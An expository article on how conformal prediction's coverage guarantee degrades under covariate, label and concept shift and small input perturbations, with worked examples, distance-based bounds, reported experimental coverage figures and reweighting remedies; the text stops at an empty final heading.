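# Robustness of conformal prediction under distribution shift

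## Conformal prediction and the ways data can change

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns a model's output into a set of answers that contains the true answer with a probability the user chooses in advance. For example, an image classifier might return the single label "cat", while conformal prediction might return "cat or dog". If the user chooses 90%, at least nine in ten such sets contain the right label on average. The method works with any predictive model, from a linear regression to a neural network, and assumes nothing about the shape of the data's distribution, but the new data must resemble the data used for calibration. When the data changes, for example because cameras age, patients differ between hospitals, or prices rise, the probability drifts from its chosen value. Users can't see this drift without the true answers for the new data.

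The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) traces conformal prediction to work by Alexander Gammerman, Vladimir Vovk and Vladimir Vapnik in 1998. Harris Papadopoulos and colleagues introduced split conformal prediction, the version most people now use, in 2002.

### The procedure

Conformal prediction needs a score s(x, y) that measures how badly a possible answer y fits an input x, according to the model. The input might be a photograph or a patient's record, and the answer might be a label or a number.

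1. Train a model on one part of the labelled data and define the score from it.
2. Take n labelled examples that played no part in training, the calibration set, and compute the score of each one with its true answer.
3. Choose the permitted error rate α, sort the n scores, and take the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest as the threshold q. (The brackets mean "round up".)
4. For a new input x, admit to the prediction set every answer y with s(x, y) ≤ q.

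The calibration examples must be kept out of training because a model fits its training examples more closely than new ones. Scores computed on the training data would be too low, and so would the threshold. An older variant, full conformal prediction, needs no separate calibration set but retrains the model once for every candidate answer, which is rarely practical with a large network.

Let the score of an answer be one minus the probability that a classifier assigns to it. Suppose the calibration set has nine examples, with scores 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, and the user permits an error rate of α = 0.2. Then (9+1)(1−0.2) = 8, so the threshold is the eighth smallest score, q = 0.8. For a new photograph, the classifier assigns probabilities of 0.55 to cat, 0.30 to dog and 0.15 to fox, which give scores of 0.45, 0.70 and 0.85. The prediction set includes cat and dog but not fox, because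 only fox's score exceeds the threshold.

The n+1 in the formula matters when there are few calibration examples. Eight of the nine calibration scores, or 89%, are at or below 0.8. But a new score can fall in ten positions relative to those nine (below the lowest, between two neighbours, or above the highest), and only eight of the ten are below 0.8, so the correct coverage figure is 80%. If the same user asked for 95% coverage, the formula would require the tenth smallest of nine scores, which doesn't exist, so the method would set q to infinity and include every answer. Useful sets therefore require α ≥ 1/(n+1), and in practice far more data than that minimum. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) gives 500 examples as a moderate size for a calibration set.

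### Why the guarantee holds

Coverage is the probability that the prediction set contains the true answer. The proof that coverage is at least 1−α assumes that the examples are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Independent draws from a single distribution are exchangeable. Draws without replacement from a finite pool are also exchangeable, although they are not independent.

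Angelopoulos and Bates give a proof that takes only a few lines when no two scores are equal. Write r for ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉.

1. Training settles the score function before calibration begins. If the n calibration examples and the new example are exchangeable, then their n+1 scores are exchangeable too.
2. The new example's score is therefore equally likely to hold any rank from 1 to n+1, and the probability that it is no larger than the r-th smallest calibration score is r/(n+1).
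3. The prediction set contains the true answer exactly when the true answer's score is at most q, and q is the r-th smallest calibration score. Coverage is therefore r/(n+1), which is at least 1−α.

Rounding up adds less than 1/(n+1) to the coverage, so without ties between scores, coverage also stays below 1−α+1/(n+1). Ties can push coverage above this upper limit, but they don't affect the lower limit. Adding a little random noise to the scores breaks the ties.

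This argument doesn't depend on the quality of the model. A classifier that guesses at random has the same guarantee as a good one, but its sets are too large to be useful. A better model produces smaller sets, where size means the number of answers in the set, or the width of the interval when the answer is a number.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The 1−α coverage is averaged jointly over random draws of the calibration set, the new input and its answer, so coverage can be lower for particular calibration sets or kinds of input.

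Someone who deploys a system has only one calibration set, and the threshold it gives may by chance cover less than the target. For independent data without ties, Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the coverage from a given calibration set follows a Beta distribution with parameters (1−α)(n+1) and α(n+1), provided these are whole numbers. In the nine-score example this is Beta(8, 2), which has a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.12, and about one calibration set in five gives true coverage below 0.70. With 999 examples the standard deviation falls to 0.013.

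Coverage can also be very uneven between classes. If nine in ten patients at a clinic in summer have a cold and one in ten has flu, a procedure can meet a 90% coverage target with prediction sets that always contain "cold" for the patients with colds and never contain "flu" for the patients with flu. The remedy is to compute a separate threshold for each class from that class's calibration examples. This requires roughly 1/α examples of every class, because a class with fewer is included in every prediction set.

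No general method gives a useful coverage guarantee for each individual input. A doctor, for example, would like 90% coverage for patients of exactly one age, weight and blood pressure. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that when inputs vary continuously, a procedure that guaranteed this for every possible distribution would have to include any given answer with probability at least 1−α, which is 90% here. If the answer is a number, the expected width of the interval is infinite. A procedure could meet the same requirement without using the data, by returning all possible answers 90% of the time and none otherwise.

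These gaps matter more once the data change, because average coverage can fail when the mix of inputs or classes changes. Coverage that held for every input would still hold under any change in the mix of inputs, and coverage that held for every class would still hold under any change in the mix of classes.

### Three scores

The guarantee holds for any score, but the choice of score determines what the sets look like.

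When the answer is a number and the model predicts f(x), the usual score is the absolute residual, s(x, y) = |y − f(x)|. The prediction set is then the interval from f(x) − q to f(x) + q. Its width is the same for every input, which is a drawback when some inputs are harder to predict than others.

Most classifiers end in a softmax, a function that turns the network's raw outputs into positive numbers that sum to one, so that each can serve as an estimated probability. Writing p(y | x) for the number assigned to the answer y, a common score is 1 − p(y | x), as in the photograph example. The set then contains every answer with a probability of at least 1 − q. (The textbook uses −p(y | x), which shifts all the scores by one and changes no set.)

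Most classifiers minimise the negative log-probability, −log p(y | x), in training. It rises whenever 1 − p rises, so it ranks examples in the same order and yields the same prediction sets. Real coverage is therefore also the same, however the data change. In the example, q = 0.8 becomes q = 1.61, and cat, dog and fox score 0.60, 1.20 and 1.90. The two scores do change at different rates. When a probability falls from 0.02 to 0.01, 1 − p rises by 0.01 and −log p rises by 0.69. Any argument about coverage that depends on how fast the score can change therefore applies differently to the two scores.

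### How data change

Let P be the distribution of the calibration examples and Q the test distribution, meaning the distribution of the examples encountered in use. The guarantee assumes that P and Q are the same. Four kinds of difference between them have names.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the relation between input and answer stays the same. For example, suppose a hospital calibrates a diagnostic tool on mostly young patients and lends it to a clinic with mostly old ones. The patients differ, but the same symptoms at the same age point to the same illnesses in both places.

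Under label shift, the proportions of the answers change, but the inputs that go with each answer keep the same distribution. For example, flu is more common in winter than in summer, but it causes the same symptoms in both seasons. The probability of an answer given an input therefore changes, and the same cough is more likely to be caused by flu in winter.

Concept shift is a change in the relation between input and answer. For example, if a flat of a given size on a given street sells for more this year than last, a model of house prices goes out of date even though the flats are the same.

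A small worst-case perturbation changes an individual input by at most some distance ε, in whichever direction does the most harm. For example, someone could alter the pixels of a road sign photograph too slightly for a driver to notice, but enough to make a classifier mistake it for a different sign. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (Massena, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) cites work in which such minimal changes broke the conformal guarantee. A guarantee against the worst case also covers accidental changes within ε, such as sensor noise.

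Real changes often combine more than one kind of shift. Xu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein-Regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift*, use "joint distribution shift" for covariate shift, concept shift or both at once, and regard it as the common case in practice. Distinguishing the kinds is still useful because they call for different methods. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) lists separate conformal methods for covariate shift and for label shift, and others that protect against every distribution within a stated neighbourhood. It also reports that, without labels from the new distribution, no rule can recover the right threshold for every class under every possible joint shift.

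### Where the proof fails

All of these changes break the proof at the same step. The new example is no longer exchangeable with the calibration examples, so its score is no longer equally likely to hold each of the n+1 ranks. The prediction set still contains the true answer exactly when that answer's score is at most q, but the probability of this is no longer r/(n+1).

Covariate shift shows this most clearly, and Angelopoulos and colleagues explain it with a population of two groups, one of which tends to have lower scores. Suppose 90% of the hospital's calibration patients are young, and at the threshold q the sets cover 95% of young patients and 45% of old ones. Overall coverage is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.90. At a clinic where half the patients are old, coverage falls to 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.70, even though the model, the threshold and the coverage within each group are the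 same. The calibration set has too many low scores to represent the clinic's patients, so q is too small for them.

The coverage gap is the difference between coverage on P and coverage on Q at the same threshold. Here it is 0.20. Using the same threshold separates the effect of the shift from chance variation in the calibration sample, because an unlucky sample gives a q that lowers coverage on both distributions.

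Label shift works the same way, with classes instead of groups. If flu rises from 10% of the clinic's cases in summer to 40% in winter, coverage falls from 90% to 60%.

Concept shift changes the scores themselves. Suppose q is £20,000 for the house-price model and every price then rises by £30,000. The interval around each prediction now contains the true price only for flats that the model used to overprice by between £10,000 and £50,000. Checking the inputs alone would not reveal the problem.

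Perturbations differ from the other changes in that the original photograph is still exchangeable with the calibration examples, so its true label scores at most q with probability at least 1−α. But the model receives the altered photograph, for which the same label may score above q. The loss of coverage depends on how much a perturbation of size ε can raise the score.

### Measuring smoothness and distance

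The Lipschitz constant of a function is the most its output can change per unit of change in its input. A function f has Lipschitz constant k if |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ k‖x − x′‖ for every pair of inputs x and x′, where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between them. For a score, k refers to changes in the input x with the answer y held fixed. If a score has k = 2, moving the input by 0.1 can raise a score of 0.7 to at most 0.9, which would be enough to cross a threshold of 0.8.

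The absolute residual inherits its constant from the model: if f(x) changes by at most k per unit, so does |y − f(x)|. For the classification scores the difference in sharpness noted above comes back. As a function of the probability p, 1 − p has a Lipschitz constant of 1, while −log p has no finite constant at all, because its slope, 1/p in size, grows without limit as p approaches zero. (As functions of the network's raw outputs, before the softmax, both have finite constants.)

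The size of a shift needs a measure as well, and three are in common use.

Total variation distance is the smallest fraction of probability that must move to turn one distribution into another. Equivalently, it is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. A fair coin and a coin that lands heads 70% of the time are 0.2 apart. Replacing a fraction ρ of the examples with arbitrary ones shifts the distribution by a total variation distance of at most ρ.

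Wasserstein distance also counts how far the probability travels. It is the least average distance over all ways of rearranging one distribution into the other:

W₁(P, Q) = min E‖z − z′‖,

where the minimum runs over all ways of pairing examples z from P with examples z′ from Q. If half the probability moves by 0.2 and the other half stays put, the distance is 0.1. The infinity version, W∞, uses the largest distance in place of the average, and in the same case it is 0.2. When nobody can move any example further than ε, W∞ is at most ε.

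The measures can disagree wildly about the same change. The table starts from a distribution with all its probability at the point 0.

| Change | Total variation | W₁ | W∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything moves by 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Half moves by 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| One hundredth moves by 100 | 0.01 | 1 | 100 |

A faint change to every photograph is the largest possible shift in total variation but a tiny one in either Wasserstein distance. If a few files are severely corrupted instead, the shift is small in total variation and large in both Wasserstein distances. Xu and colleagues also object to total variation for conformal prediction in particular, because it does not reflect where two score distributions differ, while the coverage gap depends on how they differ at the threshold.

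A smooth score function limits how far the scores can move when the inputs shift. Xu and colleagues prove that a function with Lipschitz constant k multiplies the W₁ distance by at most k. For example, if the inputs shift by 0.1 and k = 2, the scores of a fixed answer shift by at most 0.2. We can therefore bound coverage if we know the size of the shift but not its direction.

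## Measuring how far coverage falls

Since a prediction set contains the true answer exactly when that answer's score is at most q, a shift can change coverage at a given threshold only by changing how the scores of the true answers are distributed. Write F_P(t) for the probability that the true answer's score is at most t when the example comes from P, and F_Q(t) for the same probability under Q. (Statisticians call these cumulative distribution functions.) Coverage is F_P(q) on the calibration distribution and F_Q(q) on the test distribution, so

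coverage gap = F_P(q) − F_Q(q).

At the clinic with older patients, the coverage gap was 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20. The gap is negative when the shift lowers the scores, because coverage then rises above its target. The sets are then larger than necessary. Xu and colleagues count this as an error too, so they take the absolute value of the difference.

A large change in the inputs can leave the coverage gap at zero. For example, if a new camera prints the date in a corner of the image that the classifier doesn't use, every photograph changes but the scores stay the same. A tiny change can lower coverage substantially if many scores are just below q.

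### The total variation bound

Someone who knows only the distance between P and Q can still limit the gap. "The true answer's score is at most q" is an event, so its probabilities under P and Q can differ by at most the total variation distance (TV):

F_P(q) − F_Q(q) ≤ TV(scores under P, scores under Q) ≤ TV(P, Q).

The second step holds because every event about the scores is also an event about the examples. If someone replaces a fraction ρ = 0.02 of the examples with arbitrary ones, coverage falls by at most two percentage points for any model and score.

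This argument assumes that all the calibration examples come from P. Often they come from several years or several places, and some resemble the new example more than others do. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, prove a bound for this case. They give the i-th calibration example a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, and give the new example a weight of 1 and a provisional score of infinity. The threshold is the smallest score at which the examples scoring no higher hold at least a fraction 1−α of the total weight. If every wᵢ is 1, this is the ordinary threshold. Their theorem is

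coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σ w̃ᵢ · TV(R, Rⁱ),

where w̃ᵢ is wᵢ divided by the total weight, R is the list of all n+1 scores, and Rⁱ is the same list after the i-th calibration example and the new example have traded places. With exchangeable data the trade makes no difference to the distribution, so every term is zero and the usual guarantee returns, with any weights.

If the examples are independent, each term is at most twice the total variation distance between the distributions of the two swapped examples, because the swap puts both in the wrong position. When all the calibration data come from P, the direct argument above gives a bound about half as large, so the theorem is mainly useful when the calibration data come from more than one distribution.

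Suppose 1,000 calibration examples arrived in order, and the distribution changed abruptly before the last 300. With equal weights, the theorem's bound on the loss of coverage is 700/1,001, or 0.70. If the latest example has a weight of 0.99, the one before it 0.99², and so on, the bound falls to 0.99³⁰⁰, about 0.05, however drastic the change was. These weights also make the threshold noisier, because they add up to less than 100. Setting every weight to zero would remove the loss but make every interval infinite.

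The weights must be fixed before anyone sees the data. An analyst who looked at the scores first and gave less weight to the large ones would lower the threshold and lose the guarantee. For weights that depend on the data, Barber and colleagues replace each distance with a distance conditional on the weights.

They also prove that if no scores tie, any excess over 1−α is smaller than the same sum plus the new example's share of the weight. The sum therefore limits how far coverage can move in either direction, but it can't be used to predict the direction. Coverage tends to fall if the answers become noisier over time and rise if they become more predictable.

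The distance is hard to estimate in practice. Between two sets of raw images it is often close to 1, as with the faint change to every photograph in the previous section, and the bound then guarantees nothing. The distance between scores can be far smaller, because a score is a single number and leaves out whatever the model ignores. But computing the scores of the true answers on Q requires labels from Q. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) object in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* that nobody can estimate the distance in the theorem without those labels.

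### Equal distances, different gaps

Two shifts with the same total variation distance can affect coverage very differently. If the calibration scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and q = 0.9, coverage is 0.90. The table compares two shifts from this starting point that each move 5% of the scores.

| Shift | Total variation | W₁ | Coverage at q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores from 0 to 0.05 rise by 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.90 |
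| Scores from 0.85 to 0.90 rise by 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.85 |

The total variation bound allows a coverage loss of 0.05 for both shifts. The first shift causes no loss, because the scores that rise are still below 0.9. The second causes the full 0.05, because the scores cross the threshold.

The Wasserstein distance ranks these two shifts the wrong way round. For distributions of a single number, W₁ is the area between the two cumulative curves:

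W₁ = ∫ |F_P(t) − F_Q(t)| dt.

This measure adds up the coverage gap over every possible threshold. The first shift lowers coverage by 0.05 at every threshold from 0.05 to 0.50, which matters to someone who wants 30% coverage but not to someone who wants 90%.

Xu and colleagues give a pair of shifts for which W₁ reflects the change in coverage better than total variation distance does. Both shifts start from scores spread evenly between 0 and 1. The first moves the top 5% of scores down to between 0.90 and 0.95, and the second moves the top 4% down to between 0 and 0.04. The first has the larger total variation distance (0.05 against 0.04) but a far smaller W₁ (0.0025 against 0.0384). At q = 0.9, the first leaves coverage at 0.90 and the second raises it to 0.94.

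Neither distance determines the coverage gap at a single threshold, so finding out which one tracks it better partly requires experiments. Xu and colleagues compared them on six regression datasets, covering aircraft noise, road traffic and the spread of epidemics. For each dataset they trained a small neural network, applied ordinary conformal prediction to many shifted test sets, and averaged the absolute coverage gap over values of α from 0.1 to 0.9. They computed Spearman's rank correlation between this average and each distance. A correlation of 1 would mean that ranking the test sets by distance gives the same order as ranking them by average gap.

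| Dataset | W₁ | Total variation |
|---|---|---|
| Airfoil noise | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| Traffic, PeMSD4 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Traffic, PeMSD8 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Traffic, Seattle | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Epidemics, US states | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Epidemics, Japanese prefectures | 0.57 | 0.37 |

W₁ correlates most strongly with the coverage gap on five of the six datasets, and total variation does on PeMSD4. Some of the margins are small. On the airfoil data, the two correlations differ by less than their standard deviations, which are 0.24 and 0.16. The test's design also favours W₁, because a distance that adds up the gap over all thresholds should track a gap averaged over many values of α. The results are therefore good evidence for using W₁ as a general measure of lost coverage, as Xu and colleagues do when they train models to reduce it, but weaker evidence that it tracks the coverage gap at the 90% level.

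### Estimating the gap without labels

New inputs are usually plentiful, while their true answers are scarce or arrive late. Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, show how to bound the damage from inputs alone. (Optimal transport is the branch of mathematics to which Wasserstein distances belong.) They work with the total coverage gap, which is the absolute gap averaged over all values of α from 0 to 1. If M is the greatest density of the calibration scores, they prove that

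total coverage gap ≤ M · W₁(scores under P, scores under Q).

For evenly spread scores, M is 1 and the two sides are equal, so the shifts in the first table have total gaps of 0.025 and 0.0025.

The right-hand side still needs the scores of the true answers. In classification, however, the model gives a score to every possible label, and the true label's score must be one of them. For the photograph that scored 0.45 for cat, 0.70 for dog and 0.85 for fox, the true score lies between 0.45 and 0.85. Taking the lowest score of every test input gives one cumulative curve, F_low, and taking the highest gives another, F_high. The unknown curve F_Q lies between them at every threshold. Correia and Louizos go from F_P to F_Q by way of each outer curve in turn and average the two results:

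total coverage gap ≤ ½ · E[ |F_P − F_low| + |F_P − F_high| + F_low − F_high ],

where E is the average over calibration scores.

At a single threshold q, the outer curve F_low(q) is the share of test inputs whose prediction set contains at least one label, and the outer curve F_high(q) is the share whose set contains every label. True coverage lies between the two. With a thousand classes, almost no useful set contains every label, so the lower limit, F_high(q), is near zero. Correia and Louizos derive a bound for a fixed α, but report that it is loose and of limited practical use unless the outer curves are close to the truth.

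They get a narrower range by guessing labels. For one curve they draw each test label from the model's own probabilities, which treats the model as perfectly calibrated, and for the other they draw labels uniformly at random, which treats its predictions as uninformative. The true curve usually lies between these two in their experiments, but it doesn't have to. If the model is underconfident, for example, the true scores could be lower than its probabilities suggest.

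Even the guaranteed version of the bound is a poor warning signal. If F_P also lies between the outer curves, the bound reduces to the average distance between those curves, which can be large even when there is no shift. Correcting for sampling error makes the bound larger. Correia and Louizos's correction for 90% confidence is about 0.16 with 300 calibration examples and 300 test inputs, the sizes they use in their main experiments. They use the bound mainly for recalibration, choosing weights for the calibration examples that minimise it.

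A simpler method treats the model's top label as the true one. With the usual scores, the top label has the lowest score, so this amounts to using F_low and overstates coverage. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, also used such labels to set the threshold. On mildly altered images from CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, coverage was 42% against a target of 80%, compared with 75% when the old threshold was kept.

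Any estimate of how far coverage falls needs either labels from the shifted data or an assumption about the shift, however refined the method. If house prices rise but the flats stay the same, an estimate made from the flats' features alone won't change, even if coverage has fallen.

### Measured falls

Many image experiments use ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of damage, such as noise, blur and fog, each at five levels of severity, to photographs from 1,000 classes. Correia and Louizos calibrated on clean photographs for 90% coverage. They also tested iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, where the shift is natural. Siahkali and colleagues aimed for 80% coverage and altered the appearance of small images while adding noise. The table gives the results with the threshold left unchanged. Its last column gives the average set size after recalibrating on labelled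 examples from the shifted data, which restores coverage to about its target.

| Test data | Target | Coverage | Average set size | Size needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C, severity 1 | 90% | 78.7% | 2.7 | 10.7 |
| ImageNet-C, severity 3 | 90% | 58.7% | 3.3 | 80.1 |
| ImageNet-C, severity 5 | 90% | 29.8% | 3.3 | 338.6 |
| iWildCam | 90% | 79.6% | 24.4 | 51.6 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits), strongest shift | 80% | 23.9% | 0.4 | 5.5 |
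| CIFAR-10, strongest shift | 80% | 30.0% | 0.8 | 5.1 |
| CIFAR-100, strongest shift | 80% | 56.0% | 5.0 | 17.1 |

Set size gives almost no warning of these failures. On ImageNet-C, the average set grows only from 2.7 labels to 3.3 while coverage drops by almost 50 points. On MNIST, the average shrinks from 0.73 labels at the mildest shift to 0.41 at the strongest. An average below one means that many sets are empty. A user who takes a small set as a sign of confidence would trust the model most under the strongest shift, where it fails most often.

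The size of the fall varies widely, even on one benchmark. At severity 5, the ImageNet-C average of 29.8% has a standard deviation of 19 points. For Gaussian noise alone, *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) reports mean coverage of 87% at severity 1 and 50% at severity 5, again with a 90% target. Coverage measured with one model and one type of corruption is therefore a poor predictor of coverage with others.

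Barber and colleagues found a milder loss of coverage in unaltered data. They used full conformal prediction with a 90% target to predict electricity transfers between two Australian states over two and a half years, and coverage was 85.2%. Shuffling the data, which makes it exchangeable, raised coverage to 89.9%, so the drift over time accounts for the loss. Most of the loss came during a long stretch in the middle of the period, when the transfers were noisier, and coverage later recovered. Multiplying each observation's weight by 0.99 for every step back in time raised average coverage to 89.0% and made the intervals about 7% wider.

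Conformal prediction also loses coverage under distribution shift when applied to language models. Lin and colleagues used MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions on subjects from law to physics, and calibrated on questions from one domain before testing on another. Standard conformal prediction sets included the right answer less often than intended, especially when the domains were very different. This is hard to correct because prompts have so many dimensions that estimates of how their distribution has changed are unreliable.

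### Checking coverage with labelled examples

The direct way to measure coverage on Q is to label some examples from Q and count how many of the prediction sets contain the true answer. Each example is a hit or a miss, so the count follows a binomial distribution. If true coverage is c and there are m labelled examples, the measured share has a standard error of

√( c(1−c) / m ).

When coverage is near 90%, a 95% confidence interval of ±5 points requires about 140 labelled examples, ±2 points about 860, and ±1 point about 3,500. Halving the margin of error requires four times as many examples. The number of classes and the size of the model don't affect these sample sizes.

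Detecting a large fall in coverage takes far fewer labeled examples than measuring coverage precisely. Suppose someone labels 100 examples and signals a fall if 84 or fewer of the prediction sets contain the true answer. This rule gives a false alarm about 4% of the time if coverage is still 90%, and detects a drop to 80% about 87% of the time. Thirty examples would almost always be enough to detect a fall like the one at severity 3 on ImageNet-C. Detecting a fall from 90% to 88% nine times in ten, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, takes about 2,000 examples.

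The labelled examples have to be a random sample of the cases the system encounters. If a hospital confirms diagnoses only for patients who come back, the check measures coverage only for those patients. Low measured coverage may be due to an unlucky calibration set rather than the shift. Measuring coverage on fresh labelled examples from P, at the same q, separates the two causes. With m examples from each distribution, the standard error of the estimated gap in coverage is about 1.4 times that of a single measurement.

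### Classes that fail while the average holds

The colds and flu example showed that average coverage can be sound even when the sets always miss one class. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) describes the same failure in a model that has memorised 90% of the population and learned nothing that applies to the rest.

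Experiments in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* show how often real shifts come close to this. Each row of the table uses a 90% coverage target and a single threshold from the original data. The fourth column gives the average coverage for the tenth of classes with the lowest coverage.

| Shift | Classes | Overall | Weakest tenth | Worst class |
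|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home, clip art to photographs | 65 | 0.981 | 0.815 | 0.192 |
| DomainNet, sketches to photographs | 345 | 0.972 | 0.869 | 0.456 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted images | 100 | 0.838 | 0.564 | 0.387 |
| NTU, human actions by new people | 60 | 0.881 | 0.735 | 0.699 |
| NTU to a different action dataset | 5 | 0.501 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

On Office-Home, overall coverage is well above its target, yet in one class four in five prediction sets omit the true label. If the 65 classes were equally common, raising that class's coverage to the overall level would add only 1.2 percentage points to the average. The system would easily pass a check of overall coverage on a thousand labelled examples.

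The previous section's remedy for uneven coverage, a separate threshold for each class, assumes that the scores within each class stay the same. When they change, the effect is hard to predict from the thresholds alone. On Office-Home, separate thresholds set on the original data raised coverage of the worst class from 0.192 to 0.864, while the average set grew from 1.6 labels to 3.3. On DomainNet, they raised coverage of the worst class to 0.617 but lowered that of the weakest tenth from 0.869 to 0.780, and the sets nearly tripled in size. On the last shift in the table, they had almost no effect.

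Unlabelled data can't show which threshold is needed either. Suppose the new photographs fall into two kinds, A and B, and the label "fox" has high scores on kind A and low scores on kind B. If all the foxes are in kind B, a low threshold covers them. If some photographs of kind A also show foxes, only a high threshold covers them all. The photographs are the same in both cases, so any method that doesn't use their labels returns the same sets. If it covers the foxes in the second case, it adds "fox" needlessly to sets in the first.

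Labelled examples do answer the question, but each class needs its own. With m labelled examples of a class, the probability that even their highest score is below the correct threshold for 90% coverage is 0.9ᵐ. To be 95% confident about 60 classes at once, the procedure in the same work requires this probability to be at most 0.05/120 for each class, which takes 74 examples per class, or 4,440 in all. If a class has fewer, the procedure sets its threshold to infinity and includes it in every prediction set. Rare classes require even more labelling when the examples are sampled at random. If one new example in a thousand belongs to a class, finding 74 of them means labelling about 74,000.

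## Recalibrating with data from the new distribution

Labelling thousands of new examples is expensive, but a smaller labelled set or unlabelled inputs can often restore much of the lost coverage. Unlabelled inputs are enough if only the mix of inputs has changed. If the classes look different, unlabelled inputs help only as far as the classifier can still recognise them. A few hundred labelled examples make both assumptions unnecessary, and with a steady supply of labels the threshold can be updated as the distribution keeps changing.

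### Weighting the calibration examples

Under covariate shift, the calibration set has the right kinds of example in the wrong proportions. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, correct the proportions with weights. The weight of an input is its likelihood ratio,

w(x) = (density of x under Q) / (density of x under P),

so a kind of patient four times as common at the clinic as at the hospital has a weight of 4. The threshold q is again the smallest score at or below which at least a fraction 1−α of the total weight lies, with the new example counted at infinity, as in the method of Barber and colleagues. Their weights are fixed in advance, whereas these come from the inputs, including the new one, so the threshold can differ from one new input to the next.

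Suppose 80% of a hospital's patients are young, but only half of a clinic's are. The weights are 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for young patients and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for old ones. Only the ratio between the weights matters, so we can use 1 and 4 instead. The table shows five calibration patients, and the last three columns give the share of the total weight at or below each score.

| Score | Patient | Weight | Share, unweighted | Share, new patient young | Share, new patient old |
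|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | young | 1 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| 0.2 | young | 1 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| 0.3 | young | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | young | 1 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| 0.8 | old | 4 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| ∞ | new patient | 1 or 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For 60% coverage, the ordinary threshold is 0.4 and the weighted threshold is 0.8, whether the new patient is young or old. For 80% coverage, the weighted threshold is still 0.8 for a young patient, but it is infinite for an old patient because one old calibration patient is too little evidence for a tighter set. The old patient's set therefore includes every answer.

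In the ordinary proof, exchangeability implies that, given the n+1 examples in unknown order, each is equally likely to be the new one. Under covariate shift, the probability that a given example is the new one is instead proportional to its weight, and the rest of the proof is unchanged. Coverage is therefore at least 1−α for any model and any score, provided the weights are correct and every kind of input in Q also occurs in P. Coverage has no general upper bound close to 1−α, because a single example with a large weight can make the threshold jump.

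In practice, w(x) is not known exactly, so Tibshirani and colleagues estimate it by training a second classifier to distinguish new inputs from calibration inputs. If this classifier gives an input probability p of being new, the input's estimated weight is proportional to p/(1−p). The whole procedure requires no labels from Q.

One test of this weighting used 1,503 measurements of aircraft wing noise, with a 90% coverage target and an artificial shift in two of the five input variables. Over 5,000 random splits, ordinary conformal prediction covered 82.2% of the shifted examples on average. Weighting with the true ratios covered 90.8%, and weighting with ratios estimated by either logistic regression or a random forest covered 91.0%. The random forest's intervals varied more in length and were sometimes much longer.

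The same approach works for label shift. Angelopoulos and colleagues explain that the likelihood ratio in this case compares how frequent each answer is in the new and old data. If flu rises from 10% of cases to 40% and the rest are colds, each flu patient in the calibration set has a weight of 4 and each cold patient has a weight of 0.67. However, unlabelled inputs give only indirect evidence of the new frequencies.

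### Where weighting fails

If the clinic treats children and the hospital never did, no weighting of the hospital's patients can make them represent children. A child's likelihood ratio is infinite, so the correct prediction set for a child includes every possible answer. Shifts that change every input have this effect on the whole test set. A classifier can distinguish foggy photographs from clear ones almost perfectly, so weighting helps little with the image corruptions described earlier.

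Even when the distributions overlap, the estimated weights can be badly wrong. Lei and Candès showed that average coverage falls by at most half the mean absolute error of the weights, when the weights are scaled to average one. An average error of 0.1 could lower coverage by up to five percentage points. Flexible estimators are prone to extreme errors. In about 2% of the cases in the wing-noise experiment, the random forest gave an input a probability of 1 of being from the new distribution. This implies an infinite weight, so Tibshirani and colleagues capped the probabilities at 0.99.

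High-dimensional inputs make the weights harder to estimate, but sometimes the cause of the shift is simple. If two hospitals differ only in their proportions of men and women, and patients of each sex have the same distribution at both, the weight depends on sex alone. Tibshirani and colleagues point out that the only figure then needed from the second hospital is a summary one, such as its proportion of women.

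Correct weights also have a cost, because a few heavy examples dominate the threshold. A common rule of thumb for the effective sample size is

n̂ = (Σ w(xᵢ))² / Σ w(xᵢ)²,

which is 64/20 = 3.2 for the five patients in the table. In the earlier example, where old patients rise from 10% to 50%, about 360 of every 1,000 calibration examples remain by this measure. The rule predicted the extra variation in the wing-noise experiment closely: ordinary conformal prediction on unshifted data, with only n̂ calibration examples, had almost the same spread of coverage.

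Weighting does not correct for concept shift at all. If house prices rise while the flats stay the same, every weight equals one and the threshold doesn't move. Siahkali and colleagues note that weighting is also insufficient in general when each class's appearance changes, because the relation between input and answer may change too. Xu and colleagues therefore combine weighting with a change in training.

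### Coverage for the calibration set at hand

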